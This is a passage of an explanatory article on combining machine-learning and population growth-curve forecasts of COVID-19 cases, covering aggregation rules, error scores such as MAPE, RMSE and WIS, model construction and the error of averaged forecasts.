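# Combining machine-learning forecasts with population growth models: mean, median and weighted averages

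## What is being combined, and how forecasts are scored

A combined forecast, or ensemble forecast, merges the forecasts of several models into one. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in retail, energy, economics and epidemiology. The models usually resemble one another because they are trained on overlapping data with similar methods. A less common approach combines simple growth curves with machine-learning models. Heredia Cacha, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting COVID-19 spreading through an ensemble of classical and machine learning models*, tried this on COVID-19 in Spain and knew of no earlier epidemiological work that had done so.

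Suppose a health service wants to forecast new cases for each of the next 14 days. A growth curve fitted to the past month's running total of cases gives 800 new cases for day 7, while a machine-learning model trained on most of a year's data gives 1,000. The service could use only the model that did better in the past, or it could combine the two forecasts, most simply by averaging them to get 900.

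### The component models

Component models are the models whose forecasts are combined. The growth curve in the example is a population model, an equation with a few parameters that the forecaster fits to a running total. Biologists use such equations for populations, animals and tumours that grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they near a limit. The running total of cases in an epidemic wave often has the same S shape. To fit the curve, the forecaster finds the parameter values that bring it closest to the observed total. The forecaster then extends the curve and subtracts each day's total from the next to get daily cases.

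A machine-learning model learns from past examples how inputs relate to the value to be forecast, rather than starting with an equation for the process. In the Spanish work, the inputs were the previous 14 days' case counts and, in some versions, older figures on vaccination, travel and weather.

Unlike population models and machine-learning models, mechanistic models describe infection itself, using equations that move people between groups such as susceptible, infectious and recovered. Heredia Cacha and colleagues would have needed counts of recovered patients to build one, but Spain had stopped publishing them in May 2020, so they used four population models and four machine-learning models instead. Each set of four is a model family, a group of component models that are built on the same principle and tend to have similar errors.

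### Three aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the formula that combines the component forecasts. The mean and median of two forecasts are always equal, so we now assume the health service adds a second machine-learning model, which predicts 1,500 cases for day 7. The three forecasts are then 800, 1,000 and 1,500, which we write as f₁, f₂ and f₃, or as f₁ to fₙ when there are n forecasts.

The **mean** adds the forecasts and divides by their number:

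(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n = (800 + 1,000 + 1,500) / 3 = 1,100

The **median** is the middle forecast once they stand in order of size, or the halfway point between the middle two if their number is even:

median(800, 1,000, 1,500) = 1,000

The **weighted average** multiplies each forecast by a weight, with the weights summing to one:

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Heredia Cacha and colleagues made each weight proportional to the inverse of the model's past error. If the growth curve's typical past error was 100 cases and that of each machine-learning model was 200, the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼:

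½ × 800 + ¼ × 1,000 + ¼ × 1,500 = 1,025

The forecaster repeats the calculation for each of the 14 days. The weighted average is a trained rule, since its weights come from past accuracy. The mean and the median are untrained rules, which treat all component models alike, so a family with more models has more influence. In this example, two of the three models use machine learning, which gives that family two thirds of the weight in the mean. The Spanish combination avoided this imbalance because it had four models from each family.

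### Origins of the method

The idea of combining estimates is much older than the practice of combining forecasts. Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, traces it to Laplace, who in 1818 derived a formula for combining two estimates of the same quantity but judged it unusable without knowing how the errors were distributed. In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to its actual weight. Most forecasters date the modern field from work by Reid in 1968 and 1969 and, above all, from a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. *The Combination of Forecasts*, reprinted in Granger (2001), combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on past errors, and showed that the result could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Bates and Granger argued that discarding the worse forecast nearly always throws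 away useful information, because that forecast may use variables that the other lacks or assume a different form of relationship between the variables. A growth curve and a machine-learning model with travel data differ in both respects. But Bates and Granger cautioned that a difference in assumed form does not necessarily make the combination more accurate than the better of the two forecasts. Twenty years later, Clemen's annotated bibliography listed more than 200 items and mainly concluded that combining substantially improves accuracy. Clemen also found that simple methods often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. Later authors called this pattern the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory well-chosen weights should be more accurate.

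### Averaging is different from coupling

All three rules merge finished forecasts. Wang and colleagues likewise limit their review to forecasts from "separate" and "non-interfering" models. A growth or epidemic equation can also be coupled with machine learning, which means feeding the output or equations of one model into the other to produce a single forecast. For instance, some groups have added machine learning as an extra layer on top of an epidemic model.

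Physics-informed neural networks are a current example of coupling. The quantity that training minimises includes a penalty for breaking the equations of an epidemic. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (Rama, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares one such network with a mechanistic model that uses the same equations. The mechanistic model was slightly more accurate on two synthetic epidemics. The network had lower errors on London's first COVID-19 wave, but both did worse than a simple baseline without epidemiology.

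Results like these are little help in judging the mean or the median, because a coupled system produces no separate forecasts to compare. Averaging keeps the components separate, so a forecaster can score each one alone, remove it, and check whether its errors offset those of the others. *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averaged the influenza forecasts of two machine-learning models and one statistical model, and the combination came first in the 2023/24 forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Because the components stayed separate, the team could look for the source of this success, which they attributed mainly to one of the machine-learning models, trained on several data sources and locations at once. The win is therefore weaker evidence for averaging than it looks.

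### Bias, variance and error correlation

An error here is the forecast minus the true value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. (Statisticians often subtract the other way round, which flips every sign.) A model's bias is the average of its signed errors. The variance of its errors is their average squared distance from the bias, and it measures how much they scatter.

A model can have little bias and still be inaccurate. The textbook chapter *Error measures* gives an example in which the true values alternate between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 is wrong by 1 every time, but its errors alternate in sign and its bias is zero. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 has a bias of −0.5, yet it is always closer to the truth. The two properties add up in a simple way:

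mean squared error = bias² + variance of errors

For the constant forecast this gives 0 + 1 = 1, and for the alternating one 0.25 + 0 = 0.25.

With two models, a third property matters: error correlation, which measures how closely their errors rise and fall together around each model's own average error. It runs from −1 to 1. Models with opposite biases can still have positively correlated errors. Suppose a growth curve misses by −30, −10 and −50 cases on three days, while a machine-learning model misses by +50, +70 and +30. The growth curve is always too low and the machine-learning model always too high, but their errors rise and fall by the same amounts, so the correlation is exactly 1. Averaging the two forecasts gives errors of +10, +30 and −10, which removes most of the bias but none of the scatter.

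### Horizon and held-back data

Errors usually grow with the horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast reaches. Heredia Cacha and colleagues stopped at 14 days, arguing that later outcomes depend on future control measures, vaccinations and weather. They measured a 14-day forecast's error as the average over its 14 days, which can hide how the error changes with the horizon. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, advise also looking at each horizon separately, because scores at long horizons tend to vary more and can dominate the total.

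A fair score also needs data that played no part in building the forecast. A machine-learning model learns from the training set. The forecaster then uses the validation set, which is held back from training, to set weights and make other choices. The test set is used only to score the finished forecast. If the forecaster chose the weights on the test set, the weighted average would look better than it is, because the weights would have been fitted to the same data used to score it.

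In the Spanish work, the test set ran from 2 October to 31 December 2021, the validation set covered the 30 days before it, and the machine-learning models trained on the earlier part of the year. The population models did not need a long history, and the team refitted them to the 30 days before each forecast. The split was sound, but the validation month was calm and the Omicron variant dominated the test period, so the weights were based on conditions that soon changed.

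### Two scores for single-number forecasts

The mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE, is the average size of the error as a share of the true value. The root-mean-square error, or RMSE, is the square root of the average squared error. For forecasts f and true values y on n days:

MAPE = (100% / n) × Σ |f − y| / y

RMSE = √( Σ (f − y)² / n )

The two can rank the same forecasts in opposite order. Take four days on which cases rise steeply:

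| | True cases | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 110 | 150 |
| Day 2 | 200 | 210 | 260 |
| Day 3 | 500 | 480 | 560 |
| Day 4 | 1,000 | 700 | 950 |
| MAPE | | 12.25% | 24.25% |
| RMSE | | 150.5 | 55.2 |

Forecast A has percentage errors of 10, 5, 4 and 30, against 50, 30, 12 and 5 for forecast B, so A is clearly better on MAPE. It is just as clearly worse on RMSE, because its miss of 300 cases on day 4 accounts for 99% of its total squared error. That miss adds less to MAPE than B's miss of 50 cases on day 1, because it is a 30% error and B's is a 50% error.

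In Spain, when Heredia Cacha and colleagues gave their machine-learning models vaccination, travel and weather data, the MAPE of the models' mean forecast fell from 0.599 to 0.505, but its RMSE rose from 9,510 to 10,033 cases. The RMSE mostly reflected the Omicron weeks, when cases and errors were largest. When the team scored the pre-Omicron and Omicron weeks separately, the two measures agreed.

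RMSE is measured in cases, which is useful to someone who has to provide beds. It is a poor way to compare methods across many series of different sizes, because the largest errors have too much influence on the result. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, cite a forecasting competition with 1,001 series in which five series dominated the RMSE rankings. In their own tests, they ranked forecasting methods on different samples of series, and the average correlation between rankings was 0.20 under RMSE and 0.50 under MAPE.

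MAPE has a different fault, a bias towards forecasts that are too low. If the true count is 100 and forecasts cannot be negative, the worst possible low forecast is 0, an error of 100%. Errors for high forecasts have no upper limit, and a forecast of 300 is already off by 200%. *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) recounts that Armstrong had pointed out this asymmetry by the mid-1980s. Misses of equal size around the same true value do count equally: 90 and 110 are both 10% away from 100. The bias appears when the outcome is uncertain. *Error measures* illustrates it with a fair die, whose average roll is 3.5. Over many rolls, a constant forecast of 3.5 has a MAPE of 71%, while a constant forecast of 2 has a MAPE of 52%. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that even a flat forecast of zero, which has a MAPE of 100%, can beat a serious forecast.

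In Spain, the population growth models tended to forecast too low and the machine-learning models too high, so MAPE can bias a comparison between them in favour of the growth models.

MAPE also fails on days with no cases, because it divides by zero. A "symmetric" version avoids this, but Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, notes that it equals 2 whenever the true value is zero, whatever the forecast. A simpler fix is to divide the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all true values. For the table above, this gives 18.9% for forecast A and 12.2% for forecast B, reversing the MAPE ranking.

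### A score for forecasts with stated uncertainty

Many epidemic forecasts come as a set of quantiles. Each quantile is a value that the outcome is forecast to stay below with a stated probability, so the 10% and 90% quantiles enclose an 80% interval. These forecasts are usually scored with the weighted interval score (WIS), where lower is better. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on disease forecasting from wastewater, describes WIS as the field's de facto standard.

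Bracher and colleagues build it up from single intervals. Let an interval run from l to u and leave out a probability α, so that α is 0.2 for an 80% interval. Its interval score is its width plus a penalty if the true value y falls outside:

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y is outside)

WIS combines the scores of K such intervals with the absolute error of the median forecast m:

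WIS = [ ½ × |y − m| + Σ (α/2) × IS ] / (K + ½)

Suppose a forecast has a median of 1,000 cases and an 80% interval from 800 to 1,300, and 1,400 cases occur. The interval score is 500 + 10 × 100 = 1,500, and WIS is (½ × 400 + 0.1 × 1,500) / 1.5, or about 233. A wider interval would have avoided the penalty but added to the width. Because of this trade-off, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting quantiles they do not believe. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts from many teams in the United States, asks for a median and 11 intervals, 23 quantiles in all. WIS also equals the average, over the quantiles, of a penalty that weighs misses above and below each quantile according to its stated probability. For a single-number forecast, WIS is the absolute error.

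## Building the population models and the machine-learning models

The way Heredia Cacha and colleagues built their eight models explains much of how the forecasts go wrong.

### The four growth equations

Let p(t) be the running total of cases on day t. Each population model is a differential equation for dp/dt, the rate at which the total grows, which is roughly the number of new cases per day. Solving the equation gives the total on any day.

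| Model | Speed of growth, dp/dt | Solution, p(t) | Ceiling | Total at the peak of daily cases, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | ap − bp² | 1 / (c·e^(−at) + b/a) | a/b | 50% |
| Gompertz | ap − bp·ln p | exp(a/b + c·e^(−bt)) | e^(a/b) | 37% |
| Richards | (a/s)·p·[1 − (p/K)^s] | (c·e^(−at) + K^(−s))^(−1/s) | K | (1 + s)^(−1/s) |
| Von Bertalanffy | a·p^(3/4) − bp | (a/b + c·e^(−bt/4))⁴ | (a/b)⁴ | 32% |

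All four curves rise towards a ceiling, which is the final size of the wave. Changing the parameter c shifts the whole curve earlier or later in time.

In the logistic model, a is the early growth rate. While the total is small, the term bp² has little effect, and an a of 0.1 means growth of about 10% a day. As the total rises, bp² slows the growth until the total levels off at a/b. In the Gompertz model, the daily percentage growth shrinks at a constant rate, b, and for a given b, a determines the total's ceiling. The Richards model adds a parameter s, which moves the peak of daily cases earlier or later in the wave. Von Bertalanffy devised the last model to describe the growth of fish. In that model, a scales the gain in body mass and b scales the loss.

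Heredia Cacha and colleagues print the von Bertalanffy equation with a plus sign, as a·p^m + b·p^n with m = 3/4 and n = 1. Their solution fits only a minus sign. To see why, let u = p^(1/4), so that

du/dt = ¼·p^(−3/4)·dp/dt

With a plus sign, this equals ¼(a + bu), and the total grows without limit for positive a and b. With a minus sign, it equals ¼(a − bu), whose solution is u = a/b + c·e^(−bt/4). Raising u to the fourth power gives the solution in the table.

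The four growth models are closely related. *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak* (2020) treats the logistic and von Bertalanffy curves as members of the Richards family. Setting s = 1 in the Richards solution gives the logistic curve, s = −¼ gives the von Bertalanffy curve, and the Gompertz curve is the limit as s approaches zero. Averaging all four therefore combines versions of one curve, whose errors are likely to be similar.

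### Fitting a curve to the last 30 days

The forecaster takes the running totals y for the last 30 days and looks for the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors:

Σ (p(t) − y(t))²

No simple formula gives the best parameter values, so Heredia Cacha and colleagues used a search routine from the SciPy software library. The routine starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum. A poor starting guess can leave the search stuck on a poor fit.

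In a preprint of the same paper, Heredia Cacha, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and colleagues (2022) calculate the starting values from the totals at three points in time. For the logistic curve, 1/p(t) = b/a + c·e^(−at), so 1/p falls towards a constant. If the points are equally spaced, h days apart, the second fall in 1/p is e^(−ah) times the first, which gives a. The same method works for the Gompertz curve using ln p in place of 1/p, and for the von Bertalanffy curve using p^(1/4). The search for the Richards parameters starts from the fitted logistic curve, with s = 1.

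Suppose a wave's running total was 2,000 at the start of the 30-day window, 8,000 after 15 days and 20,000 after 30 days. The values of 1/p are 0.0005, 0.000125 and 0.00005, which fall by 0.000375 and then by 0.000075. The second fall is one fifth of the first, so e^(−15a) = 0.2 and a = 0.107. Solving for the other two parameters gives a ceiling a/b of 32,000 and a c of 0.00046875. The curve is

p(t) = 32,000 / (1 + 15·e^(−0.1073t))

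A least-squares search would now adjust these values to fit all 30 daily totals. For simplicity, assume the fit is already exact. Subtracting each day's total from the next gives the daily forecasts:

| Days ahead | Total the day before | Total that day | New cases, logistic | New cases, Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,793 | 793 | 997 |
| 7 | 24,331 | 24,939 | 608 | 1,105 |
| 14 | 27,857 | 28,229 | 372 | 1,184 |

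The last column comes from a Gompertz curve through the same three points, with a ceiling of about 119,000 instead of 32,000. The wave has already peaked on the logistic curve, while daily cases on the Gompertz curve are still rising two weeks later. Yet the two running totals never differ by more than 4% within the 30-day window. Fitting all 30 totals would help choose between the curves, but real waves follow neither exactly.

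A close fit to a running total is therefore weak evidence that the forecast will be good. *Using generalized logistics regression to forecast population infected by Covid-19* (2020) fitted a Gompertz curve to Spain's total up to 31 March 2020 and reported an R² of 0.9994, so the curve accounted for almost all the variation in the total. In the example above, the Gompertz curve would have an R² above 0.99 on data that followed the logistic curve perfectly, but its forecast for day 14 would be three times too high. An error of 100 cases is 0.5% of a total of 20,000 but 12.5% of the new cases on a day with 800.

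The same caution applies to scoring, because a running total includes every case already counted on the day of the forecast, so part of the answer is known in advance. Kriston (2020), in *Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth*, used a logistic model at the end of March 2020 to forecast the running total in 251 regions. Accuracy was very high in nearly all regions after two weeks and still high in most after a month. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a comparison of West Nile virus forecasts, shows a similar effect. From one week ahead to two, the median WIS rose by about 20–40% for the number of mosquitoes but only modestly for human cases, which the forecasters counted cumulatively.

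### Why the Spanish team did not use a compartmental model

Compartmental models are the mechanistic models introduced earlier, with the groups of people as compartments. To estimate how quickly people leave the infectious group, Heredia Cacha and colleagues wanted daily counts of recoveries or of active cases. The counts are linked by

confirmed = active + recovered + deceased

After Spain stopped publishing recoveries, the team could not separate active from recovered patients, because confirmed cases minus deaths gave only their sum. A growth curve, however, needs only confirmed cases.

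The missing data made a compartmental model harder to build, but Rama and colleagues still fitted one to London's weekly deaths without any recovery counts. They took an average infectious period of 2.5 days from earlier research and estimated only the reproduction number (how many people one case infects at the start) and the delay in reporting deaths. Their forecast therefore depends on an infectious period that may not suit a new variant or another country.

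### What a growth curve cannot foresee

The data give almost no information about a growth curve's ceiling until growth starts to slow. At a total of 1,000 cases, the logistic curve above gives 104 new cases a day with a ceiling of 32,000 and 107 with a ceiling of 320,000. Ordinary noise in the daily counts would hide that difference.

Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same limit with a related method in *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*. Their method scales down any model's forecasts as predicted cases accumulate, to reflect the shrinking number of people who can still catch the disease. It estimates the strength of this correction, a single parameter, from the errors of past forecasts. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, the estimate stayed at zero until the first wave began to slow, so the correction did nothing during the early rise but improved the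 forecasts of the second peak.

A new wave is harder to fit, because the running total slows down as one wave ends and speeds up as the next begins, whereas the four growth curves can only speed up and then slow down. The fit improves only once the new wave fills most of the 30-day window, and until then the forecasts tend to be too low. The equations also have no terms for a new variant, a lockdown or a change in testing. These limits help to explain why the Spanish growth-curve forecasts were too low, most severely when Omicron arrived.

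### The four machine-learning models

Each of the four models forecasts only one day ahead.

A random forest averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Each tree sorts its training examples using a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether yesterday's count was above 5,000. Its forecast for a new case is the average outcome of the training examples that have the same answers as that case.

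Gradient boosting also uses decision trees, but builds them one after another, training each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A setting called the learning rate limits how much of each correction the model applies.

The k-nearest-neighbours method finds the k training examples whose inputs are closest to the current ones. Its forecast is the average of what happened next in those examples.

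Kernel ridge regression compares the current inputs with every training example. The forecast is a weighted sum of these similarities. In the Spanish version, similarity decreases smoothly with distance. Training sets the weights to match past outcomes, with a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from fitting random fluctuations.

All four models have settings to choose, such as the depth of the trees or the value of k. Heredia Cacha and colleagues tried combinations of settings using five-fold cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts and scored each combination on every part in turn, after training on the other four. For a time series, this makes the scores slightly too favourable, since some models were trained on days later than those they were scored on.

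The four models also forecast poorly when cases rise above past levels. Random forests and nearest neighbours only average past outcomes, so they cannot forecast more cases than the highest daily count in the training data. Boosted trees rarely forecast far above that count. The kernel model's forecast drifts towards a fixed value when the inputs resemble no past example. Heredia Cacha and colleagues attribute the poor Omicron forecasts to changed dynamics, since the same amount of travel led to more infections than before. But even with unchanged dynamics, these models would forecast poorly in a wave much larger than any in their training data.

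### Inputs and recursive forecasting

The 14 past case counts are called lags, where lag 1 is yesterday's count and lag 14 is the count from two weeks ago. The data on vaccination, mobility (how much people travel) and weather come from 14 days before the day being forecast, because these factors take time to affect case counts. The team chose two weeks partly because most of the vaccines protect fully about two weeks after the second dose, and partly because earlier research had linked changes in mobility to case growth two to four weeks later.

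To forecast more than one day ahead, the model uses its own forecasts as inputs. This is recursive forecasting. If n is the last day with known data, the inputs are:

| Day to forecast | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | … | Lag 14 | Vaccination, mobility and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n + 1 | cases on day n | cases on day n − 1 | … | cases on day n − 13 | day n − 13 |
| n + 2 | forecast for n + 1 | cases on day n | … | cases on day n − 12 | day n − 12 |
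| n + 3 | forecast for n + 2 | forecast for n + 1 | … | cases on day n − 11 | day n − 11 |
| n + 14 | forecast for n + 13 | forecast for n + 12 | … | cases on day n | day n |

By the last row, 13 of the 14 case counts are forecasts. Because the models use the other data with a delay, even the forecast for day n + 14 needs vaccination, mobility and weather data only up to day n, so these inputs don't have to be forecast.

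The team prepared those data so that the forecasts would not use information from the future. The mobility figures covered only Wednesdays and Sundays. For Mondays and Tuesdays the team used the previous Wednesday's value, because a forecaster on a Monday could not know that week's Wednesday figure. The vaccination counts were weekly. In the training data the team filled in the days between known values with a smooth curve, but in the validation and test data they only extended the line forward from the last known value. For weather they used seven-day averages of temperature and rainfall, with rainfall in place of humidity, which the records lacked.

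The most recent case counts influenced the forecasts most. The additional data mainly adjusted a rough estimate that was already close to the latest counts. Adding the day of the week as an input did not help, even though Spain recorded fewer cases at weekends.

### How a small error grows by day 14

Recursive forecasting can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the true number of cases stays at 1,000 a day, and a model forecasts each day as 2% more than the day before. On day 1 it gives 1,020 cases. It then treats 1,020 as the latest count and adds another 2%, and so on:

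| Days ahead | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 × 1.02 = 1,020 | 2% |
| 7 | 1,000 × 1.02⁷ = 1,149 | 15% |
| 14 | 1,000 × 1.02¹⁴ = 1,319 | 32% |

How fast the error grows depends on how the model uses its lags. If it forecast 2% more than the average of all 14 lags, the true counts among them would limit the error on day 14 to only 5%. The Spanish models relied mostly on the latest lags, so they are closer to the first model. A small but steady one-day bias is also more dangerous than random errors of the same size. If the 2% errors in the first model were random and independent instead of always too high, the typical error on day 14 would be about 7%, because many of them would cancel.

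Heredia Cacha and colleagues also tried forecasting all 14 days at once, which avoids the feedback, but the results were substantially worse. They suggest that forecasting one day at a time was a simpler task for the models. Growth curves need no feedback because the fitted equation gives every future day directly. Their errors still grow with the horizon when the estimated ceiling is wrong, as the gap between the logistic and Gompertz forecasts shows.

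### Which models lose accuracy fastest

In the calm Spanish validation month, the population models and the machine-learning models performed about equally well at short horizons, but the machine-learning models got worse faster as the horizon lengthened. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some support for expecting the same pattern elsewhere.

*EpiCastBench* (Panja, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 40 epidemic datasets, with horizons of 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data. Random forests and gradient boosting were competitive with the best models at the shortest horizon but fell behind at longer ones. TimesFM and Chronos-2, which had already been trained on large collections of other time series, performed best overall. Their advantage was less consistent on short series with many zeros, where simpler machine-learning models were sometimes more accurate. All models were run with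 default settings. The benchmark shows that some machine-learning models lose accuracy faster than others as the horizon lengthens, but it included no growth curves or mechanistic models, so it doesn't show whether population models would stay accurate for longer.

In *Predictive Modeling of Enterovirus Hospital Burden Using Machine Learning*, a random forest for hospital visits in Taiwan also lost accuracy quickly, with its R² on pre-pandemic data falling from 0.84 one week ahead to 0.51 four weeks ahead. Results from Gibson and colleagues suggest why a growth curve might help at such horizons. They corrected three statistical models of COVID-19 hospital admissions for the shrinking number of susceptible people. At 7 days, the effect on average error ranged from a 2% increase to a 6% reduction. At 28 days, the correction reduced the error of all three models by 11–15%. The Gompertz curve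 is a special case of the equation behind this correction, so a fitted growth curve may contribute similar information once a wave has started to slow.

Results from London's first COVID-19 wave point the other way. Rama and colleagues measured errors relative to a simple baseline. From one week ahead to four, the relative error rose by 113% for the mechanistic model but by only 34% for the physics-informed network. The London forecasts left out lockdowns and changes in behaviour, and both models greatly overestimated deaths before and around the peak. On synthetic epidemics that followed its equations, the mechanistic model did better at almost every horizon. Knowing the equations helped much more when they described the epidemic well.

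*Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (2026) also found that the most accurate model depended on the data. On a dataset of susceptible and infected populations, a mechanistic model whose parameters could change over time had an average error of about 10%, and gradient boosting and a neural network did notably worse. On another dataset, the neural network had the lowest error, at 2.2%, compared with 3.0% for the mechanistic model and 10.8% for gradient boosting. *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals* reports that simple statistical models based on past counts often did best at short horizons, while a flexible neural network could stay reliable for longer.

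These comparisons do not support a general rule that machine learning works better in the short term and equations in the long term. Few of them include a population model, and the models called "mechanistic" vary widely in detail. Rankings also change from one forecast to the next. In *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, each of 14 models ranked best at some point and worst at another. Forecasters therefore have to measure how errors grow in their own series.

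### The error record to keep before combining

Measuring a model's bias and RMSE requires forecasts from many past dates, each made only with the data available at the time. For every model, date and horizon, the forecaster records the forecast, the true value and the signed error. The forecaster then calculates each model's bias and RMSE separately for each horizon. Otherwise, a model that is 100 cases too low on day 1 and 100 too high on day 14 could appear to have no bias.

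With e for the signed error and sums over all forecast dates, the error correlation between models i and j at the same horizon is

r = Σ (eᵢ − biasᵢ)(eⱼ − biasⱼ) / √( Σ (eᵢ − biasᵢ)² × Σ (eⱼ − biasⱼ)² )

The eight models in the Spanish set-up would form 28 pairs, with six within the population family, six within the machine-learning family and 16 between the two. Comparing the average correlation in these three groups shows whether the families make different errors. If the correlation is as high between families as within them, the second family adds little beyond its different bias.

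Using different methods does not guarantee a low correlation between models. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, tested combinations of forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub for five countries over a year. They classified the models as mechanistic, semi-mechanistic or statistical, and compared combinations of a single type with combinations of several. Mixed combinations were not clearly better. Accuracy also had no clear relationship with how far apart the models' forecasts were. There were few single-type combinations, so they could have missed a modest benefit from mixing types, but the result is a good reason to calculate correlations instead of inferring them from the type of method.

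The estimates need more data than they may seem to. A 30-day validation set holds 17 complete 14-day forecasts, one for each possible starting day, but only two that do not overlap. Neighbouring forecasts cover mostly the same days and tend to have similar errors, so the 17 forecasts contain far less information than 17 separate tests would. Errors measured in cases are also largest during large waves, which can therefore largely determine the correlation. Recording ln(forecast / true value) as well gives equal weight to equal percentage errors, provided neither number is zero.

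The forecaster should also note whether cases were rising, falling or stable on each date, and calculate the figures separately for each phase that has enough data. In Spain, the two families of models had opposite biases during a calm month, but this changed once Omicron spread. The machine-learning forecasts were still too high at short horizons, but at longer horizons both they and the growth curves were too low. A record from the calm month alone would have shown only biases that offset each other.

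## Averaging with equal weights

Suppose a machine-learning model forecasts 130 cases for a certain day, a growth curve forecasts 80, and 100 occur. The mean of the two forecasts is 105, which is off by 5 cases because their errors, +30 and −20, have opposite signs and largely cancel.

Now suppose the growth curve had forecast 110. The mean would be 120, which misses by 20. That is better than the machine-learning model's miss of 30 but worse than the growth curve's miss of 10.

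The mean of two forecasts is more accurate than both only if their errors have opposite signs and the larger error is less than three times the smaller in size. For example, if the actual population is 100, the growth curve forecasts 95 and the machine-learning model forecasts 130, the mean of 112.5 misses by 12.5, while the growth curve misses by only 5.

### The identity behind the example

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact relation between the error of a mean and the errors of its components. Let f̄ be the mean of n forecasts and y the true value. Each component's error is its distance from the mean plus the mean's own error:

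fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fᵢ − y)² = (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(fᵢ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

The next step is to average this over all n forecasts. The distances fᵢ − f̄ always sum to zero, so the middle term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives

(f̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The squared error of the mean equals the average squared error of the components minus their average squared distance from the mean. The last term measures how much the forecasts disagree. For the two examples:

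| Forecasts (truth = 100) | Average squared error | Disagreement | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 and 80 | (900 + 400) / 2 = 650 | 25² = 625 | 25 = 5² |
| 130 and 110 | (900 + 100) / 2 = 500 | 10² = 100 | 400 = 20² |

The same proof works for a weighted average if the weights sum to one and both averages on the right-hand side use those weights. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) shows this line by line.

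Disagreement cannot be negative, so the squared error of the mean is never larger than the average squared error of its components. Reporting that the mean beat this average is therefore uninformative, because it could not have done worse. The comparison that matters is with the best component, and the identity does not guarantee that the mean will match it.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) complain in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* that people often cite this result as the reason all ensembles work, although it holds only for squared error and the mean. With absolute error, the basis of MAPE, the error of the mean still never exceeds the average error of its components, but the two are equal when the forecasts are all too high or all too low. The forecasts of 130 and 110 miss by 20 on average, and so does their mean.

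### Why more disagreement is not always better

A forecaster can calculate the disagreement before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that the disagreement sets a lower limit on the average squared error of the components. Forecasts of 130 and 80 have a disagreement of 625, so at least one of them will miss by 25 cases or more. Close agreement does not guarantee small errors, since two models can agree and both be wrong.

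Wood and colleagues argue against seeking models that disagree as much as possible, because a change that increases disagreement usually changes the components' accuracy too. If the growth curve had forecast 30 cases instead of 80, the disagreement would have quadrupled to 2,500. But the average squared error would have risen from 650 to 2,900, and the mean would have missed by 20 cases instead of 5.

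Krogh and Vedelsby found the same trade-off in an experiment. They trained five neural networks on 200 examples and withheld a different set of examples from each, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss of training data. Withholding 40 examples from each network left the error of the mean unchanged. In other set-ups, the error was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

### Repeated forecasts

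The identity holds on every date, so it also holds for averages over many dates. Rewriting the error of the mean in terms of bias, variance and correlation helps show where the disagreement comes from.

Let the error of model i be eᵢ = biasᵢ + uᵢ, where uᵢ is the part that varies from date to date and averages zero. Assume that uᵢ has the same variance s² for all N models and that every pair of models has the same error correlation r. The error of the mean forecast is the mean of the errors:

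b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N

Here b is the average of the N biases. The variance of the second part contains N terms of size s², one for each model, and N(N − 1) terms of size r·s², one for each ordered pair of different models:

(1/N²) × [N·s² + N(N − 1)·r·s²] = r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N

Adding the squared bias gives the expected squared error of the mean:

**b² + r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/N**

Adding models shrinks only the last term. The first two stay the same unless the new models change the average bias or the correlation.

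*Infectious disease forecasting using multi-model ensembles*, a master's thesis by Grimbeck (2026), adds the variance of the outcome to the same formula and describes this term as a floor for every aggregation rule. But in the thesis each forecast equals the actual outcome plus an error, so the outcome cancels when the forecast is scored against it. In real epidemics, surprises that no model foresees push all the errors in the same direction, so the formula already accounts for them through r.

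### What eight models in two families are worth

If eight unbiased models each have an RMSE of 100 cases, s² is 10,000. If their errors were independent, the expected squared error of the mean would be 10,000 / 8 = 1,250, which is an RMSE of about 35 cases.

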